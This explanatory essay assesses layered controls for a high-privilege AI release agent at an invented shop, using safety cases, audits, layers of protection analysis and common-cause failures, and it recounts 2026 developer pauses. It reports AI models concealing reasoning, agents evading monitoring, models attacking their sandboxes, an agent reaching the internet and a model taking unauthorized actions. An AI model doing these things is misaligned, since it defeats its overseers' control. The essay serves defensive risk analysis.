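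Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers usually argue about intended use under set conditions and leave out adversarial use. A safety case for a high-privilege component can't leave out adversarial use, so it has to specify the adversary as well as the intended use.

Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He says reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. He is writing about how to slow down AI development as a whole. His objection is strongest where the case depends on how a model will behave. It is much weaker for the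 shop's third claim, because anyone can watch the practice run and check whether the orders are back.

### What an audit adds

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its rules, so it is only as demanding as those rules. If the shop's policy requires a yearly review of permissions, an auditor can confirm that the review took place even if the agent still has permission to delete backups.

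An Illinois law, SB 315, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. "Internal controls" here means arrangements such as making a senior person responsible for following the rules, not security measures such as firewalls.

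An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, sets audit rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

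That text doesn't require the auditor to attack anything. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. However, the framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its protections work. If a developer promises an independent assumed-compromise test every quarter, the auditor can check that the tests took place and that the developer acted on the results. A developer that promises only a document review can pass the audit even if no one has tried to escape its sandbox.

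| | Compliance audit | Illinois audit | Independent assumed-compromise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its rules? | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | How far can an attacker get with the component's access? |
| Main methods | Examine and interview | Examine and interview, unless the framework promises more | Test |
| A bad system can pass if | The rules are weak | The framework is weak | The testers are weaker than the component |

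An audit can also check who chose the testers, what the testers were forbidden to try, and whether the company left out any bad results. Without that check, a company could commission five tests and publish only the best result.

### Can any test vouch for the controls against a much more capable model?

One argument is that no test can show that the controls work, because testers can try only what they or their tools can think of, and a much more capable model would think of something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, makes a similar argument in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It says that lists of dangerous scenarios can't be complete, and that developers should expect "not just the unexpected, but the unexpectable".

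Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also question whether they can reliably monitor their most advanced unreleased models, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Axios's sources said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but they fit what OpenAI has published about reasoning becoming harder to monitor.

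The argument is right about tests, but some limits don't depend on how clever the component is. If the shop keeps a copy of its backups on disconnected disks in a safe, no software can delete that copy. An inspector can open the safe to confirm that the disks are disconnected, and a practice run shows whether they can restore the shop. Neither check requires guessing what a superior attacker would try. Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically, but protecting backups this way doesn't require such a guarantee.

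A very capable model might still get around this limit by persuading an engineer to connect the disks, or by corrupting the orders so slowly that months of backups hold spoiled data before anyone notices. The shop would have to keep old copies, compare them with the bank's payment records and require two people to open the safe. Ordinary staff can still check these few simple precautions, unlike the claim that the backup system has no unknown flaws, which nobody can check.

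The reply fails when the agent's job requires the dangerous path. The release agent publishes code to a public website, where it runs on servers that handle customer records. Disconnecting those servers would close the shop. If the model is far more capable than any available tester, a test that finds no problems is therefore not a good enough reason to give the agent's code access to those records.

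## How are the controls judged together, and what follows if they fall short?

The shop can grade each of its five controls and still not know how often the release agent would destroy its orders and accounts. That depends on how many controls have to fail in the same incident and whether one fault could defeat several at once.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical plants use a method called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. Safety specialists agreed at a 1997 conference that the method needed a book, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published one in 2001, according to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute to which the center belongs. Himakuntala, in *Creating a LOPA Project Report*, describes the two inputs: how often an initiating event happens, and how likely each of a series of independent layers is to fail. The analyst multiplies them:

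rate of disasters = rate of initiating events × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

For the release agent, the initiating event is a loss of control, which the shop expects once a year. Suppose the shop sets up three layers against losing both the database and its backups:

1. An engineer reviews every change before the build machine runs it.
2. The cloud account holds any request to delete backups until a second engineer approves it.
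3. A monitor checks risky commands before they run.

If each layer fails one time in ten, the rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 disasters a year, or one in 1,000 years. The three layers seem to give the factor of 1,000 that the shop requires.

The multiplication is valid only if the events are independent, as Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* points out. According to GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, the process industry's standard IEC 61511 also requires a layer to be specific, dependable and auditable. A sensor that reports high processor load isn't specific to the deletion of backups, so it doesn't count. The engineer's review is specific, but it may not be dependable, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. If the review fails half the time, the overall factor is 200.

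A layer must also be independent of the event it protects against. OpenAI lists three safeguards: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), monitoring and security measures. In LOPA, alignment belongs in the first number because it makes a loss of control rarer. It can't count again as a layer once the model has stopped doing what its operator intended. A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning is a borderline case, because the model that has gone wrong also wrote that reasoning.

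The shop may also need more than one calculation. Where several initiating events lead to the same disaster, an analyst can apply LOPA to each, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Suppose nine in ten losses of control are malfunctions, which each layer fails to stop one time in ten, and the rest are hijackings by people skilled enough to get past each layer half the time.

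- Malfunctions: 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 disasters a year
- Hijackings: 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125 disasters a year

The total is 0.0134 disasters a year, or one in about 75 years, and hijackings account for 93 per cent of it. A shop that measured its layers only on everyday mistakes would have missed nearly all of the risk. For simplicity, the rest of the example covers only one initiating event.

### One fault, several layers

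A common-cause failure is one fault or intrusion that defeats several controls at once. The usual reason is that the controls share something.

Controls often depend on the same people. If one administrator can both approve deletions and mute the monitor, whoever steals her login can do both. The shop's first two layers each need an engineer's approval, and if the same tired engineer gives both approvals, the two layers are little more than one.

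Layers can also share an identity system. If the approval rule and the monitor accept logins from the same service, a forged administrator token works on both. Similarly, a full administrator of a cloud account can usually change all the controls in it. If one vendor supplies the firewall and the monitor, a faulty update or a break-in at the vendor can disable both at once.

A newer example is a company that uses one AI model to review code, check commands and sort alerts. All three controls then share that model's blind spots. The Straits Times reported that in October METR and Redwood Research disclosed an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions at OpenAI from being monitored. Any further check that relied on those monitoring records would have missed the same actions.

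After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls to prevent, detect and mitigate harm. It also wants extra controls against attacks on the control systems themselves. This is good advice, but a policy can call controls independent when they aren't. The shop can check by tracing the access graph backwards from each layer and listing everything that could switch that layer off. Any person, account or service on more than one list is a possible common cause of failure. In the next assumed-compromise test, the testers can start with control of that shared item and see which layers still work.

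### How much a shared account costs

The shop's approval rule and monitor both run in its main cloud account. Suppose 20 per cent of each one's failures come from trouble with the account, such as a stolen administrator login, and that this always defeats both. The chance that both fail is then the sum of two parts:

- A shared failure: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Two separate failures: (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064

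In total, two of the layers fail together with probability 0.0264, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. The third layer, the engineer's review, still fails one time in ten, so the three layers let through 0.00264 of all losses of control. The overall factor is 1 ÷ 0.00264, or about 380. The shop would lose everything once in 380 years on average, 2.6 times as often as it was prepared to accept.

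All of these inputs are invented, so the factor of 380 does not measure any real risk. The calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed shared portion. The factor would be about 710 with a shared portion of 5 per cent, and about 190 with 50 per cent. According to Primatech, LOPA works with order-of-magnitude estimates, so an engineer might reasonably see little difference between 380 and 1,000.

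The shared account causes about three quarters of the joint failures (0.02 out of 0.0264). Even if the approval rule and the monitor never failed separately, these shared failures would keep the overall factor from rising above 500 (1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02)), so tuning the monitor cannot get the shop to 1,000.

### Four ways to close the gap

The shop can take away the right to delete backups, separate the administrators, add a layer of control, or not deploy the agent. Taking away the deletion right and adding a layer each have a weak version and a strong one.

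| Remedy | Factor against losing both database and backups | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the three layers as they are | 380 | 20 per cent of failures are shared |
| Remove the deletion right from the build machine only | 480 | A lost agent finds another identity with that right one time in ten |
| Add a second monitor in the same account | 490 | It fails one time in ten and shares the account's failures |
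| Separate the administrators and accounts of the two layers | 860 | The shared portion falls from 20 to 2 per cent |
| Add a layer outside the account | 3,800 | It fails one time in ten, independently of the others |
| Move the backups to an account where the agent has no rights | 10,000 | A lost agent breaks into that account one time in 100, and the review and the first monitor still have to fail |
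| Withhold deployment | No factor needed | Engineers deploy by hand |

Removing the right to delete the backups from the build machine alone helps surprisingly little, because whoever takes over the whole account can still delete everything in it. Moving the backups to a second account helps much more because it removes that right from everything the agent could plausibly take over. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, but the agent would start with no credential for the second account and no network path to it.

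Another monitor in the same account does about as badly, for the same reason. Companies often buy one after an incident because they can do so without changing how anybody works.

Reducing reach often does more than adding detection because it changes both the requirement and the result. Once the backups are out of reach, the shop needs a factor of only 10 against the loss of the database, and the review and the monitor together give 100. Even if the monitor were useless, the review alone would be just enough.

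Detection also has to work in every incident, quickly enough, and against routes that nobody has listed. Withholding a right from the agent requires no overnight staff and raises no false alarms, and checking that the right is absent is easier than measuring a monitor's failure rate. The money is better spent on detection when the agent's task needs the dangerous right, or when the operator needs to find out what an intruder took.

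Barring the agent from deploying eliminates the risk it poses, but the engineers who would deploy instead also make mistakes. The shop could compromise by letting the agent write and test code while a person starts each deployment, or by letting it deploy only some parts of the website.

### A one-page scoring table

The shop should fill in one copy of this table for each serious harm. The last two columns give the scores for the harm worked through above, before the shop had any of the three layers and after it had moved the backups and made the other repairs. The shop and the scores are invented.

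| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | At the start | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The component holds rights that can cause the harm | It would first have to gain such a right | Capable testers with its access failed to gain one | 0 | 2 |
| Network segmentation | It can change its own network rules, or nobody has checked indirect paths | It can't change them, and probes run often | Capable attackers also found no indirect path to the target | 0 | 1 |
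| Secrets management | Nobody knows which secrets it could take | An inventory exists, and staff have rehearsed revoking everything in it | The component never holds a secret that can cause the harm | 0 | 1 |
| Runtime monitoring | The harm finishes before anyone can stop it | In drills, the stop comes first | The drills are unannounced, and the monitor shares no account or administrator with the other layers | 0 | 1 |
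| Change management | The component can change or approve its own limits | Someone else approves every such change | The pipeline also refused test changes sent under the component's identity | 0 | 2 |
| **Veto:** can any single failure lead straight to irreversible harm? | | | | **Yes** | **No** |

A "yes" in the last row means the component must not run with its present access, however good the other scores are. "Single failure" covers one wrong setting, one stolen credential, one mistaken approval or one missed alert. At the start, one bad merge could have deleted the database and the backups, so under this rule the shop could not have let the component run with that access.

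The shop shouldn't add up the scores, because a total would let excellent monitoring compensate for a right to delete backups. The weighted sums used for rating harm have the same flaw. For irreversible harm, a reasonable rule is that no veto applies, no score is zero, and the factor meets the requirement with common causes included. Each score also needs a date and a piece of evidence. If the evidence was a test of the old model, the score goes back to "unknown" when the model changes.

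The veto is strict to guard against overestimating the best control. A single control that failed once in 10,000 times would do better than three mediocre ones, but nobody can show that an access rule or a monitor is that reliable against an opponent who searches for gaps. If the estimate were wrong, there would be no other control to fall back on.

In August, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, in the evaluations that led to its July disclosures. OpenAI has adopted something close to the veto as a design rule. It says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks.

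The release agent's controls are not strong enough to prevent the theft of customer records. One mistaken approval of its code could put the records on a public page, and the monitor that screens the agent's commands doesn't cover what the code does once it is published.

The shop can keep most of the agent's usefulness. It could put the product pages on servers that have no connection to customer records, and let the agent deploy only there. Engineers would write and deploy the code for accounts and payments, and the agent could at most suggest changes. The assessment therefore allows the agent to deploy the product pages, with the backups in a separate account, but not anything that runs on servers connected to customer records.

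### Who may accept the risk that is left

Some risk remains after every repair, and a named person has to accept it. That person needs the authority to stop the agent and pay for better controls, and should be accountable for any harm. The team that built the agent is a poor choice because its members want to see the agent running. The security team should describe the risk but not accept it, since it neither gains from the agent nor controls the budget. US federal agencies give the job to a senior "authorizing official", who signs off on each system. In the shop, that person would be the chief executive.

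Without a rule, whoever is on duty makes the decision. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that an evaluation could keep running, they in effect accepted a risk for their whole company and for Hugging Face.

Even a chief executive can accept risk only for the shop's own losses. Customers whose records might leak haven't agreed to that risk and gain little from faster deployments. The limit on harm to outsiders should therefore be set before anyone knows what it will take to meet it, and no manager should be able to waive it to keep a launch date.

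Acceptance should also end on a set date. Suppose moving the backups takes the engineers 90 days, and the chief executive lets the agent run in the meantime with the factor of 380. The chance of disaster in that period is about 1 in 1,500. If renewals keep the agent running this way for ten years, the chance grows to about 2.6 per cent. A second renewal should need a better reason than the first. The written record should state the harm, the required and achieved factors, the known common causes and the work still to do.

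Some events should reopen the decision before that date:

- a new model, tool or permission for the component
- a failed drill, or a test that got further than the last one
- a blocked attempt by the component to exceed its limits
- the discovery that two layers share an administrator, account or supplier
- an incident elsewhere that involved the same model or the same software

If one of these happens, the agent should lose the rights in question until the named person decides again. Otherwise the old acceptance stays in force until the next meeting.

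### What developers did in 2026

AI developers faced the same decision with far more at stake. Anthropic loosened its rule on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop when it had no significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge had never been absolute, since Anthropic could revise its policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitment.

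Supporters of the change argued that the next security level would have had to withstand state-backed attackers, possibly within two years, and that Anthropic could have reached it in time only by halting development, perhaps for years. They also expected a long period in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. If one company paused during that period, it might persuade nobody and let less careful rivals take the lead. The old policy may also have distorted security work by drawing effort towards protecting model weights and away from ordinary precautions. These arguments are serious, but the same policy had pushed Anthropic to build stronger protection against misuse than it otherwise would have, and relaxing a rule when competitors are close weakens it when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

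On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its own safety framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

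The hold applied to each workload separately. On 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but OpenAI said a significant number of workloads were still waiting. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Pausing work on a model can also delay research on making it safer, because that research often needs the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the hold.

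Part of the case for release was a test in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is an encouraging sign about Astra's behaviour, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate. In LOPA's terms, it is evidence that losses of control will be rarer, but it is little help in judging what would contain one. But on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run reached the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

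Anthropic also paused some work. After its July disclosures, it stopped outside partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During that pause, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the version used in training so that the model would not learn to evade it. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier.

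An earlier effort at Anthropic shows that fixed conditions for resuming work can improve security, but only for the systems they cover. In the spring the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could go back. Most had done so by early summer. The results included fewer accounts with standing access to model weights and fewer shared internal services. But the effort had left out evaluations run by other companies, where the July incidents turned out to have happened.

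Neither company stopped developing models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), they preferred the term "pacing".

### Is pausing worth it?

The case for pausing is strongest when the harm can't be undone and the repair is known. A few weeks' delay costs money, but continuing to run the system with a known gap risks the same failure again. A pause also gives staff time to look for related faults, such as the second way out through OpenAI's package store, and gives managers a reason to pay for the repair.

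The strongest argument against pausing a workload until its controls are repaired is competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can build it safely, though he also wants the field to slow down. This argument may hold for a whole industry, but it hardly applies to a single workload with a known hole in its sandbox. A rival's progress doesn't make that sandbox any safer, and OpenAI showed in August that a developer can hold some work back while the rest continues. The argument is weaker still for the online shop, because its engineers can deploy by hand until the repairs are done.

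Pauses create pressure to declare the problem solved. Three weeks after OpenAI ended its September pause, METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had reported. In October, Anthropic planned to have a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that protect model weights better. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research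 future ones. Amodei said that no safety or security problem had prompted the six-week delay. He plans to review progress in January and extend the delay if he isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

This is closer to proper risk acceptance than the February policy was, because it has a named person, a date and the possibility of saying no. But the person who decides also runs a company that went public 11 days before the announcement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company is still racing towards superintelligence. Even readers who disagree may want someone outside the company to check in January whether the work was finished.
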